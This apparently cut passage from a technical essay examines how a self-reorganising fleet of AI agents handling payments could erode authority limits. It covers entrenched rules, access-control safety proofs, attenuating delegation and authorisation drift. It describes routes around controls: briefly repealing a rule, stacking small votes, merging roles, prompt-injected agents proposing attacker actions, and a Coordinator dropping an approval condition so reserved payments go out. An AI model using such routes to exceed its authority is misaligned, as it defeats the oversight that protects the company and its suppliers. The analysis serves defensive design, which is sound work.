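With a threshold of 4, the agents could raise the maximum number of Preparers from three to six, a change with a distance of 3, but couldn't drop the second approval, a change with a distance of 10.

The distance measure's reliability depends on its weights, which the designers have to choose before they know what the agents will propose. If the fleet measures each proposal from the rules now in force, a series of small votes can raise the amount a single Approver may accept from €500 to €5,000, even if no single vote could. Artikis also lets designated agents raise the threshold. The distance measure can therefore slow a change down, but only the core rules and the fixed top level can rule it out. If the fleet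 judges proposals by performance instead, a limit that adds time looks like a fault, as already seen in soccer teams and coding workflows.

### Duties and bans already in force

Whoever changes a rule must also decide what happens to obligations the old rule has already produced. Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer (2010), in *Programming Norm Change*, distinguish a general norm from its instances, the particular obligations and prohibitions that arise when the norm applies to a case. Their programming language has separate rules for changing norms and changing instances, so the programmer decides what happens to the instances when the norm changes.

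Suppose the Payer must pay an approved invoice within five days. The Approver approves invoice 212 on Monday, so the Payer must pay it by Saturday. On Tuesday, the fleet extends the period to ten days. The programmer can leave the duty to pay invoice 212 as it is, move its deadline or cancel it. The supplier, who expects the money by Saturday, would want the duty left unchanged.

For bans, whether repealing a rule also cancels its instances affects whether the limit survives. When agent A prepares invoice 212, the general rule on separation of duties bans A from approving it. If repealing the rule cancels that ban, the fleet can repeal the rule at noon and restore it a minute later. The specification is then identical to S₀, so an auditor who compares the two finds no difference, but A may now approve the invoice.

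The fleet can avoid this by recomputing the ban from the record of who prepared each invoice, because the restored rule then covers old invoices too. This doesn't help if A approves invoice 212 during the minute without a rule. A safer design keeps existing bans in force through any change the agents make themselves.

### Why a guarantee needs an entrenched rule

Artikis fixes the top level to stop an endless series of votes about votes. For a company that wants a guarantee, there is also a more general argument for fixing something:

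1. A limit is guaranteed only if no sequence of acts open to the agents leads to an arrangement in which the forbidden act succeeds.
2. Suppose the agents have some procedure for changing every rule, including the rules about changing rules.
3. Then some sequence of acts removes the limit.
4. The agents choose their own acts, so nobody can exclude this sequence in advance.
5. No design-time limit is therefore guaranteed. A guarantee needs at least one entrenched rule, which no procedure available to the agents can change.
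6. A rule alone can't take away an ability, as Marino and colleagues prove for their model. The entrenched rule therefore needs an enforcer, such as the software in front of the payment tool. If the agents can edit, replace or bypass the enforcer, they can perform the forbidden act with the rule still in place.
7. A guarantee therefore needs both an entrenched rule and an enforcer outside the agents' reach.

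The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. A designer could require a unanimous vote to change the limit and include one agent that will always refuse. The limit would then hold without being entrenched. But this works only while that agent stays in place and keeps refusing. The Coordinator might replace it during a reorganisation, or start a copy with different instructions and give the copy the original's vote. Adding more voters helps less than it seems if they all run on the same model, since they may make the same mistake. For limits on low-risk work, a company could reasonably accept this protection even though it isn't guaranteed.

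The first premise implies that the designers have to entrench more than the limit itself. For the payment-tool limit, they also have to fix who appoints Payers and how the software recognises one. For separation of duties, they have to fix what counts as preparing an invoice and who can alter the record of it. A fleet can have far too many sequences of steps to check by hand, so finding every one that gets around a limit is a problem for formal proof.

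*AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of autonomous agents, draws roughly this line. Agents make the rules for their tasks, and those rules run as smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The agents can't amend the meta-contracts, which contain the procedural rules, or add to the registry of contract templates. The design also relies on four clerk agents, which it treats as trusted within fixed limits on their authority. One of them, the Codifier, translates the approved rules into code. By the sixth premise, this position is sensitive, because a Codifier that mistranslates a rule changes what the system enforces without any vote.

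*AgentCity* aims to make manipulation unprofitable but doesn't guarantee to prevent it. The design is still a proposal, and its claims are hypotheses registered before the experiment.

### When the fixed rule is wrong

The usual objection to entrenchment is that fixed rules can't adapt when conditions change. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that interacting models produce outcomes that nobody can anticipate when writing a charter. It proposes making the rules, checks and evaluations part of the system, so that the system can revise its norms as it runs.

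Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, provide some evidence for the objection. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game. In each round, every agent received ten tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool, which the game multiplied by m and divided equally among the agents. One group had no added rules. In another, the agents proposed amendments every ten rounds and voted on them by majority. A third had fixed rules, which a search program had found beforehand with m set to 1.5. These rules told every agent to contribute all ten tokens and to pay a token to punish anyone who gave less.

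The researchers then lowered m without changing the fixed rules. The scores combine productivity, survival and harm, and the highest possible score is about 0.60:

| Multiplier m | No rules | Rules by vote | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At m = 1.5, if six agents each contribute ten tokens, each gets 15 back. At m = 0.75, each gets only 7.5 back, so the fixed rules force them to waste tokens. The group with fixed rules went from best to worst, although its score hardly changed, because the other two groups adapted and overtook it.

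This is a good reason not to entrench instructions about how to do a job, but a weaker reason not to entrench limits on authority. Whether "Contribute ten tokens" is right depends on m, but the reason for stopping an agent from approving its own payment is much the same however busy the month is. Some limits do contain numbers that go out of date, such as the amount above which an invoice needs two approvals.

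The experiment also gives a reason not to leave enforcement to a vote. In thirty runs across three games, the voting agents never proposed that anyone pay to punish rule-breakers. This evidence is limited because only ten of those runs were in the game described here, where agents could punish each other in this way. Some voters did propose a 5% penalty for low contributions, but Niranjani and colleagues found that such rules relied on voluntary compliance. They suggest combining the methods by starting with rules from a search and letting agents amend them. In a payments fleet, agents would have to be prevented from amending the enforcement rules.

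A company then has to decide which rules deserve this protection. Ghoroghi takes up a criterion that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed for human constitutions in 1962. Under it, each class of decision gets the procedure that minimises the expected harm to people who did not agree to the decision plus the expected time and effort of reaching agreement. Agents can set the order of work alone, since a bad choice delays a few invoices. The company can wait for a person to decide who may pay, because that choice is rarely needed and a bad one can empty the account. Ghoroghi proposes two tiers of rules, one harder to amend than the other, and a verifier independent of every agent it checks. The proposal is a research agenda, and the arrangement has not yet been tested.

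The objection is much weaker if a fleet can always tighten a limit on its own and needs outside consent only to loosen one. The fleet can then react at once to a new danger. It has to wait only when a limit has become too strict, and waiting usually does less harm than a wrong payment. This answer still conflicts on one point with *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, which calls for internal oversight. Agents can help to watch each other, but by the sixth premise they can't also control the component that has the final say.

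### Narrowing freely, widening with consent

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms*, worked out this asymmetry for groups of robots. A caste is a role tied to a set of actions. Robots change caste often, for example when a low battery forces a delivery robot to switch to patrol. The protocol sorts every change by comparing the actions of the old role with those of the new one:

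- If the new role has only some of the old role's actions and no others, the change goes ahead without the operator. Enough other robots have to confirm that it really is a narrowing.
- If the new role has more actions, and only in respects that the operator has agreed to in advance and within set bounds, the operator has to countersign.
- For any other change, the operator has to issue the role explicitly. This covers reserved roles, such as delivering medication in a hospital, and moves between roles that each have actions the other lacks.

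A narrowing requires (N + f + 1)/2 confirmations, rounded up, where N is the number of robots and f is the number that may be faulty or malicious, just under a third of N. In a group of ten, f is 3 and the robot needs seven confirmations, so at least one must come from an honest robot.

For each respect α in which roles may widen, the operator sets a bound B_α. The rule for a new role c′ is

Δ_α(c⋆, c′) ≤ B_α

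where c⋆ is a baseline role that only the operator can change, and Δ_α measures how much further c′ goes than c⋆. Say the Payer's baseline role allows payments of up to €1,000, and the bound is €4,000. The operator may then countersign a role with a ceiling of €5,000. A later request for €9,000 fails, even though it is only €4,000 above the current role, because the protocol measures from the baseline. Stepping down to a lesser role first doesn't help for the same reason. This closes the gap that a distance from the current rules leaves open.

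Qin and colleagues tested four attacks, with 7,500 attempts at each, and compared the full protocol with a version that required the operator's signature but lacked the bounds and the check on the stated reason:

| Attack | Succeeded with signature only | Succeeded with full protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Step down, then climb beyond the bound | 100% | 0% |
| Make many small widenings | 100% | 0% |
| Forge the operator's signature | 0% | 0% |
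| Forge the sensor reading that justifies the change | 100% | 0% |

The zeros for the full protocol follow from its design, so the test mainly confirms that the code matches the proofs. The other column is more informative because it shows that an operator who signs each reasonable-looking request can end up approving far more than intended, which the bounds prevent.

Most widenings didn't involve a person considering the request. Between 70% and 72% drew on an allowance that the operator had issued beforehand. For the rest, the simulation assumed a typical delay of 85 milliseconds, which is long enough for a workstation to sign but not for anyone to read the request. Human judgement therefore lies mostly in choosing the bounds, and Qin and colleagues leave a method for choosing them to future work.

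The main experiment ran real signatures and logs over a simulated network of up to 100 robots. In a separate test, up to 100 processes on one computer kept matching copies of the log, even when one process tried to make them disagree. No test has yet used physical robots, and the agents were not language models. The paper also lists attacks that the protocol doesn't stop, such as resending an old signed request.

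In the payments fleet, the operator would have to issue the Approver role before a Preparer could take it on, because each role allows actions the other does not. This would slow the company somewhat at the end of the month. The company would still need a separate ban on approving invoice 212, because the comparison covers only what roles can do, not what their holders did earlier.

Narrowing isn't always harmless either. Suppose a fleet pays every invoice after 24 hours unless an Approver stops it. An Approver that switches to a read-only role can take fewer actions, so the change counts as a narrowing and doesn't need an operator's consent. If every Approver switches, the fleet pays every invoice. Designers should therefore require outside consent before the fleet gives up a power to stop an action.

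The protocol also can't prevent a compromised robot from moving its own motors. It controls institutional power, meaning which roles the other robots and the operator recognise, but not what the robot is able to do. In a software fleet, the company can limit ability too, by keeping the bank credentials away from the agents.

### Temporary leases and a kernel that is not an agent

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) applies the separation to whole organisations of language-model agents. Teams, tools and workflows can change with every task, while the records, the rules for writing to them and the division of powers stay fixed.

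The framework distinguishes permission from privilege. Permission sets what an agent can read, use and write to, and the system enforces it by withholding files, tools or credentials. This is close to what Artikis would call physical capability. Privilege covers the changes an agent's decision may cause in the organisation, such as approving work, starting agents or altering policy, so it is a form of institutional power. An agent might need to read the whole role registry to check it, but that access should not let it appoint anyone.

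Both come in a lease, which the system issues for one task:

γ = ⟨a, τ, P, Q, b, t₀, t_exp, q⟩

Here, a is the agent, τ the task, P its permissions, Q its privileges, b its budget, t₀ and t_exp the start and expiry times, and q a handle for revoking the lease. An agent without a task has no standing authority over the organisation. If an agent starts a helper, the helper gets a narrower lease and can't widen it. The lease ends when the task ends or time runs out, so a Preparer that helped with month-end approvals doesn't keep that authority the next month.

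Agents can only propose changes to the organisation's state. A kernel, ordinary software with no language model in it, commits a proposed change e if it passes four tests:

Valid(e) = Schema(e) ∧ LeaseActive(e) ∧ Authorized(e) ∧ Precondition(e)

The symbol ∧ means "and". When the Approver proposes to mark invoice 212 as approved, the kernel checks that the proposal has the right form, the lease is still active and covers this decision, and the invoice is ready for approval. The designers could also require that a different agent prepared the invoice. The Approver's stray entry in the role registry would fail as long as the kernel is the only route to the registry, an assumption Zhu states. A single shared password or tool that bypasses the kernel would remove the protection.

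The framework also divides agents into three groups. Operators do the work. Supervisors can inspect widely, raise a flag and halt a task, but can't approve anything or replace it with their own version. These powers would suit a safety lead. Reviewers approve work and may change workflows or grant leases within a set scope, but only after the system opens a case for them, because they can't open their own.

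How much approval a change needs depends on how far its effects spread and how easy it is to undo. A Reviewer can make a material but reversible change alone, but a major change also needs approval from a person, a fixed software check or another Reviewer.

This falls short of the argument's conclusion in two ways. If both keys come from Reviewers, nobody outside the fleet has agreed to the change, and Zhu acknowledges that agents running on the same model can share blind spots. The reversibility test can also mislead. Giving another agent access to the payment tool looks reversible because a Reviewer can revoke the lease later, but revoking it doesn't undo payments already made. A payments fleet should classify a grant by the worst act it allows, and require a person's key for any grant that lets a new agent pay.

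Zhu's prototype and small tests show that the system can be built, but not that it performs better or more safely than others. Zhu plans a second paper comparing it with a single strong agent, with roles written in prompts, and with fixed workflows. That paper will also test what the leases and the separation of groups each contribute by removing them one at a time.

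## Whether it can be proved that no reorganisation leaks a permission

A kernel or payment gate checks one proposed step at a time, but the designers need to know whether any sequence of steps from S₀ and E₀ can lead to an arrangement in which the wrong agent may pay. In computer security, this is called the safety problem. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can solve it for every system. A designer can still prove a particular system safe, and some kinds of system are easy to check.

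### The access matrix

Harrison and colleagues describe a system by its access matrix, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. A subject is an active party, such as a program or an agent, and an object is anything a subject can act on, including other subjects. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object.

A fixed list of commands changes the matrix. A command can first test whether certain rights are present, and it then carries out a fixed series of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. Commands have no loops or branches, and they can't test whether a right is absent.

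Two commands are enough to describe how a payments fleet might appoint its Payers:

```
command start(x, y)
  create subject y
  enter control into (x, y)
end

command appoint(x, y, b)
  if assign in (x, b) and control in (x, y)
  then enter pay into (y, b)
end
```

At first, the Payer has the right *pay* over the bank account, and the Coordinator has the right *assign* over it. The Coordinator starts agent D, which gives the Coordinator control of D. It then appoints D, so D can now pay too.

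A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't contain it immediately before. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leaks that right. By this definition the fleet is unsafe for *pay*, but so is any system that lets people share anything. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe.

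If we exclude the Coordinator, no agent has *assign*. No command grants *assign*, and new agents start with an empty row, so no agent can ever get it. Because *appoint* requires *assign*, *pay* can't spread, however many new agents the other agents start. This proof covers infinitely many arrangements, but only if the company can trust its Coordinator, and it may not be able to if the Coordinator is a language model that reads invoices from strangers.

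### Why no algorithm works for every system

The general proof shows that an access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of states. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

In the imitation, each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject has the right *own* over the next one. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. So does the machine's state, which sits with the subject under the head. Here the tape contains W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state q with its head on the second cell:

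| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine's rule for reading X in state q is to write Y, move left and switch to state p. The matching command checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ has q and X over itself. It then replaces q and X with Y and gives s₁ the right p over itself. If the head moves right past the subject marked *end*, another command creates a new subject to serve as blank tape.

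At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix simulates the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that solved the safety problem for every matrix could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Harrison and colleagues also construct one particular set of commands that imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine. No algorithm can decide, for every starting matrix, whether these commands can leak a permission. Even a tool built for one fleet's rules could therefore face the same difficulty.

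The theorem rules out any single method that gives the right answer for every fleet. It may still be possible to prove that a particular fleet is safe, and a company that designs its own fleet can choose rules that are easy to reason about.

### Two corrections

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the original paper, neither of which overturns the main theorem (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, 2006).

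One error is Harrison and colleagues' claim that deletions never matter in systems where every command performs a single primitive operation. They reasoned that commands can't test for the absence of a right. Tripunitara and Li give a counterexample with one subject that already has right r over itself, one command that enters r and another that deletes it. In this system, r can leak only if it is deleted and then entered again. Their corrected proof treats such cases separately and reaches the original conclusion.

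The other error concerns leaks to one particular object, such as the bank account. The original paper's proof translates this question into the general one, but the translation fails in five ways. This reduction also goes in the wrong direction, since a problem that reduces to an undecidable one may itself be decidable. Tripunitara and Li reduce the general question to the single-object one, which proves that the single-object question is undecidable too.

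They also question the definition of a leak. If the Payer steps down at noon and gets the job back at one o'clock, the second appointment counts as a leak under that definition, although the matrix is the same as it was in the morning. They prefer to ask whether a right can appear in a cell where it was absent at the start, which they call simple safety. This question remains undecidable, even for one named subject, object and right.

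Simple safety fits a fleet better in most respects, since agents often leave roles and return. But it ignores a right that a single command adds and then deletes. Harrison and colleagues deliberately counted such rights, because a real program may do something between the two operations. An agent that even briefly holds the right to pay can send a transfer, so a safety analysis of a payments fleet should count them too.

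### Restrictions that make the question decidable

Two terms describe how hard the decidable cases are. Answers to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

| Restriction on the commands | Safety problem |
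|---|---|
| Each command performs one primitive operation | Decidable, NP-complete if the commands are part of the question |
| No command creates anything | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| No command deletes or destroys, and each tests at most one right | Decidable |
| No command deletes or destroys, and each tests at most two rights | Undecidable |

Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* give the two results on systems without deletion, which show how easily decidability is lost. The *appoint* command already tests two rights. The *start* command breaks the one-operation restriction because it both creates an agent and gives the creator control of it. Harrison and colleagues call the one-operation case unrealistic.

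Later models kept creation but restricted it. In *The Schematic Protection Model*, Sandhu gives every subject a type and specifies which types may create which others. The analysis is tractable if no chain of creation leads back to an earlier type, except where a type creates its own kind under a narrowing condition. A fleet in which Coordinators start Preparers and Preparers start read-only Searchers meets this requirement. It would no longer do so if a Searcher could start a Coordinator to handle a difficult query.

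Sandhu's narrowing condition is sufficient, but not necessary, for the safety problem to be solvable. In the Take-Grant model, a subject with the *take* right over another can copy its rights, and a subject with the *grant* right over another can pass its own rights to it. Slides from UC Davis (2026) use this model as an example of creation that fails the condition, yet its safety problem can be solved in time proportional to the size of the system.

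Whether safety is decidable also depends on what the fleet has to remember. Rajkumar and Sandhu, in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains*, show that safety is decidable even with unlimited creation if every attribute, such as a role, takes its values from a finite list. Separation of duties needs attributes that may have no such list, such as the name of the agent that prepared an invoice when the fleet can always start another agent. In a companion paper, *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Identifier Attribute Domains*, they recall that a single infinite attribute can make safety undecidable even without creation, so a model has to restrict such attributes if safety is to stay decidable.

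### When administrators hand out fixed roles

In role-based access control, permissions belong to roles, and administrators assign users to the roles. The safety question is whether a group of administrators can ever assign a given user to a given role. Jha, Li and colleagues analysed a standard model of this in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*. Each assignment rule in the model names the administrator's role, the new role and any preconditions. A precondition might require the user to hold one role and not another.

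| Preconditions for an appointment | Can administrators remove roles? | Are some roles mutually exclusive? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding and lacking certain roles | Yes | Yes or no | PSPACE-complete |
| Holding certain roles | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Holding and lacking certain roles | No | Yes or no | NP-complete |
| Holding certain roles | No | Yes | NP-complete |
| Holding certain roles | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
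| None | Yes | Yes | Polynomial time |

Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, also find the general problem PSPACE-complete and connect it to planning in artificial intelligence. The two problems are related because a sequence of appointments that leads to a forbidden role is a plan for reaching that role.

Allowing roles to be removed from users makes the problem harder because the shortest route to a role may then be exponentially long. Without removals, a user can gain each role at most once. Mutually exclusive roles, the usual way to write separation of duties, turn an easy problem into a PSPACE-complete one when appointments depend on roles already held. The problem stays easy if appointments have no such preconditions. The payments fleet should therefore avoid rules such as "only a former Preparer can become a Payer" unless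 there is a good reason for them.

Typical cases are easier to check than the worst cases. Jha and colleagues first discarded the rules that couldn't affect the question, then gave the rest to NuSMV, a program that searches all reachable states. One random test had 100 roles and 250 rules, of which 20 mattered, and NuSMV took 0.94 seconds. Another random test had 25 roles and 79 rules, of which 57 mattered, and took 73 seconds. In a third test, which the researchers built by hand, the shortest route to the forbidden role had at least 22 steps. NuSMV found it in 0.13 seconds, though an auditor reading the rules would probably have missed it.

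### Which case a fleet falls under

A fleet with a fixed set of agents, roles and appointment rules has finitely many arrangements. With four agents that may each hold any combination of four roles, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, arrangements, all of which a computer can examine. With 20 agents and ten roles there are 2²⁰⁰, far too many to list.

The problem is much smaller when the administrators are fixed. In the model that Jha and colleagues studied, nobody can become an administrator through the appointments under analysis, and an appointment depends only on the candidate's own roles. To learn whether D can become Payer, a program therefore has to track only D's roles. With ten roles there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, no matter how many agents join the fleet. An entrenched rule about who appoints whom thus makes the fleet easier to check as well as harder to subvert.

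If agents can do ordinary work and also appoint each other, the program has to track the other agents too. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*, by Yang, Gofman and colleagues, studies this arrangement, which is closer to a fleet where a worker can replace the Coordinator.

These analyses also assume that each role's permissions stay fixed. That is reasonable for most companies, where, as *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* (2013) points out, people change jobs far more often than the permissions of a job change, but not for an orchestrator that creates a position and writes its prompt in one step. A fleet that creates agents and grants them rights by unrestricted rules falls under the general case, which is undecidable. Letting the fleet rewrite those rules as well can't make the general question easier.

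### Delegation that only narrows

A growing fleet can operate under attenuation, the principle that delegated authority may be copied or narrowed but never widened. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that under this rule no chain of delegations can exceed the authority at its start.

Let A(g) be the set of acts that grant g allows, and let g₀ be the root grant, which somebody outside the chain issues. A trusted gate issues each further grant gₖ₊₁ only if

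A(gₖ₊₁) ⊆ A(gₖ)

The claim is that A(gₙ) ⊆ A(g₀) for a chain of any length n. The proof is by induction:

1. For n = 0, the grant is the root grant itself, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds for the first k delegations, so A(gₖ) ⊆ A(g₀).
3. The gate issued gₖ₊₁ only after checking that A(gₖ₊₁) ⊆ A(gₖ). Therefore A(gₖ₊₁) ⊆ A(g₀), and the claim holds for k + 1.

The gate also lets an act through only if the agent's grant allows it, so every act it lets through lies within A(g₀). Wei and Xiong include duties and conditions in each grant as well. A child grant must keep all of its parent's duties and conditions and may add more, and the same induction covers them.

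Suppose the company grants the Payer authority to make payments of up to €5,000 today. The Payer may give a helper authority for up to €1,000, but the helper can't give its own helper authority for €2,000. The proof holds for any number of agents, so it avoids the difficulty that creation caused in the general problem.

It does rest on several assumptions:

- **The root grant is right.** If the company allows payments of €50,000 by mistake, every later check will respect the mistake.
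- **Agents can't forge or alter grants.** Digital signatures can ensure this, as long as the signing key stays out of the agents' reach.
- **Every delegation and every act passes through the gate.** A copied bank password bypasses the proof.
- **The gate knows what each call does.** A tool labelled "update supplier" that also releases held payments would break the limit without any wrong comparison of grants.
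- **The limit applies to single acts.** Wei and Xiong observe that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases. A total budget needs a shared ledger that reserves the money before either agent can spend it.

*DelegateGuard*, by Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), implements such a gate in software. Each grant specifies a purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and the number of further delegations allowed. That number falls at every step, so chains can't grow forever. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant that descends from it, so a helper can't resume and finish a task that the user has withdrawn.

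Tran-Truong and colleagues planted malicious instructions in 45 simulated workflows. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them, but the gate blocked every such action because its decisions didn't depend on the models' judgement. The paper also proves that a gate that checks neither the content nor the quantity of what it lets through can't prevent a leak to a destination that the grant allows and an outsider can observe. Similarly, if the Payer may pay a certain supplier, attenuation won't stop it from paying that supplier's fraudulent invoice.

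Separation of duties poses a more basic problem. The theorem compares every grant with the root, so the broader the root, the less the theorem rules out. To delegate preparing, approving and paying, the Coordinator needs a grant that covers all three, and any child could then receive all three without exceeding it. If the Coordinator can't pay but appoints a Payer anyway, it confers a right it lacks, which isn't attenuation. The company can avoid both problems by issuing a separate root grant for each job, but it still has to stop one agent from collecting two of them.

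### Four reorganisations of the payments fleet

Suppose the Preparer has the tools *match* and *fill*, the Approver has *approve*, and the Payer has *transfer*. A check that looks only at current tools and roles gives these results:

| Operation | Tools afterwards | Result of the check | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the Preparer into a Matcher and a Filler | {match} and {fill} | Passes: neither has a new tool | Both inherit the Preparer's history and share its budget |
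| Merge the Preparer and the Approver | {match, fill, approve} | Fails if the check knows that the roles conflict, passes if it only looks for tools new to the fleet | Refuse to merge conflicting roles, and combine the histories in any merger allowed |
| Spawn a helper for the Preparer | {match} | Passes: the helper has fewer tools than its parent | The helper counts as the same party as its parent |
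| Reassign the Preparer as Approver | {approve} | Passes: the agent never holds both roles at once | Check each approval against the record of who prepared the invoice |

A merger gives the new agent the union of two sets of tools, which is wider than either set. If both agents' grants come from the same root, the union still lies within the root grant, so the theorem's conclusion holds even though separation of duties is lost. Taking the intersection instead would be safe, but it would leave the merged agent with no tools, because the Preparer and the Approver have none in common.

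Reassignment is harder to catch. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a bank makes the roles of loan officer and cashier mutually exclusive. Carl, a cashier, can become a loan officer if one administrator removes his old role and two others appoint him to the new ones. The analysis correctly allows this because he never holds both roles at once. But it would also miss the conflict if Carl had prepared a loan as a cashier and could then approve it as a loan officer.

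No better check of the current roles can fix this, because they are the same whoever prepared invoice 212. The fleet therefore needs a history that survives reorganisation. One way to build it is to give every agent a party, meaning the group of agents that count as one for this purpose, and to keep a set D(p) of the parties that prepared invoice p. The gate then allows agent a to approve p only if

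party(a) ∉ D(p)

The four operations update the parties as follows:

- A split or a spawn puts the new agents in their parent's party.
- A merger turns two parties into one, including any helpers that either agent had already started.
- A reassignment changes nothing.

No operation removes a party from D(p) or divides a party, so a reorganisation can never turn a forbidden approval into an allowed one. The gate must also apply the rule in reverse, so that an agent can't approve an invoice and then edit it. It must never reuse an agent's name, because a new Approver could then inherit another agent's history, or a Preparer could lose its own.

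Under this rule, if the Coordinator starts every other agent, they all belong to one party and none of them can approve anything. The company's own software would therefore have to start the Approvers, with fixed instructions. The Coordinator could still ask for another Approver when the queue grows, as long as it doesn't write the Approver's prompt.

The access matrix can't express the rule directly, because its commands can't test that an agent did *not* prepare an invoice. A designer could give an agent the right to approve each invoice, and have the command that prepares an invoice delete the agent's right to approve it. But the fleet would then fall outside the decidable cases that forbid deletion. Proving by hand that this one rule holds is easier than finding a general program that can prove it.

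### Splitting an overloaded agent automatically

*Autonomous Topology Mutation*, from July 2026, builds proof-like conditions into reorganisation. The system monitors each agent for signs of overload, such as a long queue, frequent tool errors or a mix of different kinds of work. After three high readings in a row, a language model proposes how to split the agent's tools between two child agents. A coordinator replaces the old agent and keeps its name and address, so the change is invisible to other agents.

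Three invariants, conditions that every split must preserve, govern this process:

- **Capability:** each child's tools are a subset of the parent's, and its trust level is no higher.
- **Memory:** every item in the parent's memory goes to a child that may have it, or the system drops it and logs the reason.
- **Trial:** the new team has to handle five tasks in parallel with the old agent before it takes over. It must succeed at least as often, and either work faster or expose less sensitive data.

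The main experiment consisted of 720 runs on DeepSeek-V3, covering research, coding and security tasks, with 60 runs for each combination of task and team. The coding results varied most:

| Team | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 3.3% |
| Two agents, tools split at random | 53.3% |
| Two agents, tools split by the model | 61.7% |
| Two agents, tools split by the model and memory divided | 48.3% |

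Most of the gain came from splitting at all, since a random split had only five fewer successes than the model's choice. The tools, their results and their failures were simulated. In a small test with five real Python programs, each containing one bug, the single agent and the split team each succeeded in all 15 trials, but the team took almost twice as long. The researchers had chosen the main tasks because a single agent fails at them, so the jump from 3.3% to 61.7% is weak evidence about ordinary work.

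These 720 runs provide less evidence about the invariants, because the researchers fixed each team before the task began and no agent reorganised while working. The best result also came from the version that didn't divide the memory. A separate logged run went through the whole process, from overload to replacement. It shows that the mechanism works, but not how well the invariants hold over hundreds of changes.

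The capability invariant is the attenuation rule with a different starting point, because it limits children by their parent rather than by the original role specification. If a fleet only splits agents that began with the right tools, then by induction every descendant stays within the original limit. But if an earlier merger has left one agent with *match*, *fill* and *transfer*, the system can split it into one child with *match* and another with *fill* and *transfer*. Both children satisfy the invariant, although no role in S₀ could both fill in a payment and send it.

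A stricter test would compare each child c with the designers' own list of roles R₀:

T(c) ⊆ T₀(ρ) for some role ρ in R₀

Here T(c) is the child's set of tools, and T₀(ρ) is the set the original specification gave to role ρ. The child with *fill* and *transfer* fails this test, whatever tools its parent had.

The other two invariants need changes before they could protect payments. The memory rule lets the system forget that an agent prepared invoice 212, as long as it logs a reason, so the record of who prepared what has to be stored outside the agents. The trial poses a more immediate danger, because if the new team's Payer had access to the real bank during its five trial tasks, the company would pay those invoices twice.

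## How limits weaken in delegation without any rule change

A check on roles and tools can work correctly and still miss a limit that exists only in the wording of a task. Suppose the finance manager asks the payments fleet to check this week's invoices and prepare a batch, and adds that nothing may go out until she has approved it. The Payer has the right to pay, so no rule in S₀ forbids the transfers. The manager's condition is in her request, which the Coordinator reads but the Payer may never see. If the Coordinator tells the Payer to complete this week's batch and leaves out the condition, the Payer will make the transfers without her approval, and every gate will allow them.

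Authorisation drift is the weakening of limits during delegation without any rule change. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it handoff by handoff. The paper divides a request into a goal and a boundary. The boundary contains the actions the user has reserved, the sensitive information with its permitted audience, and a critical constraint in plain words. Each handoff preserves the constraint, weakens it or leaves it out. Treating an approval as already given counts as weakening it. Drift has occurred if the constraint is weak or missing before the agent bound by it acts.

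In drift, every agent is trying to do its job, the specification stays the same, and no outsider plants instructions or takes over an agent. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, argue that a constraint remains effective only while it is available at the moment of action, attached to the authority the agent acts under, and checkable against what the action does. Someone must also be able to reconstruct afterwards why the action was allowed. The finance manager's condition no longer meets the availability requirement once the Coordinator leaves it out.

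### Hierarchies finish more work and overstep more often

Xu and colleagues built MasDrift, a benchmark of 600 simulated office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. On average, a task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, and the agents have tools for both. In one finance task, which is close to the example above, the agents must validate supplier payments and draft a batch, and they also have access to the tool that issues payments. No task includes an attacker or a malicious agent, so the only pressure to overstep is the ordinary tendency to finish a job.

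The researchers ran each task in nine arrangements:

- one agent working alone
- networks of two, four or eight peers, in which any agent can hand work to any other
- trees with one, two or three levels of supervisors above two, four or eight workers
- a four-peer network and a two-level tree whose agents have specialised roles

Five of the six model configurations used one model throughout, and the sixth mixed a strong model with a weak one. A fixed program counted the reserved actions that took effect. Averaged over the five single-model configurations, the results were:

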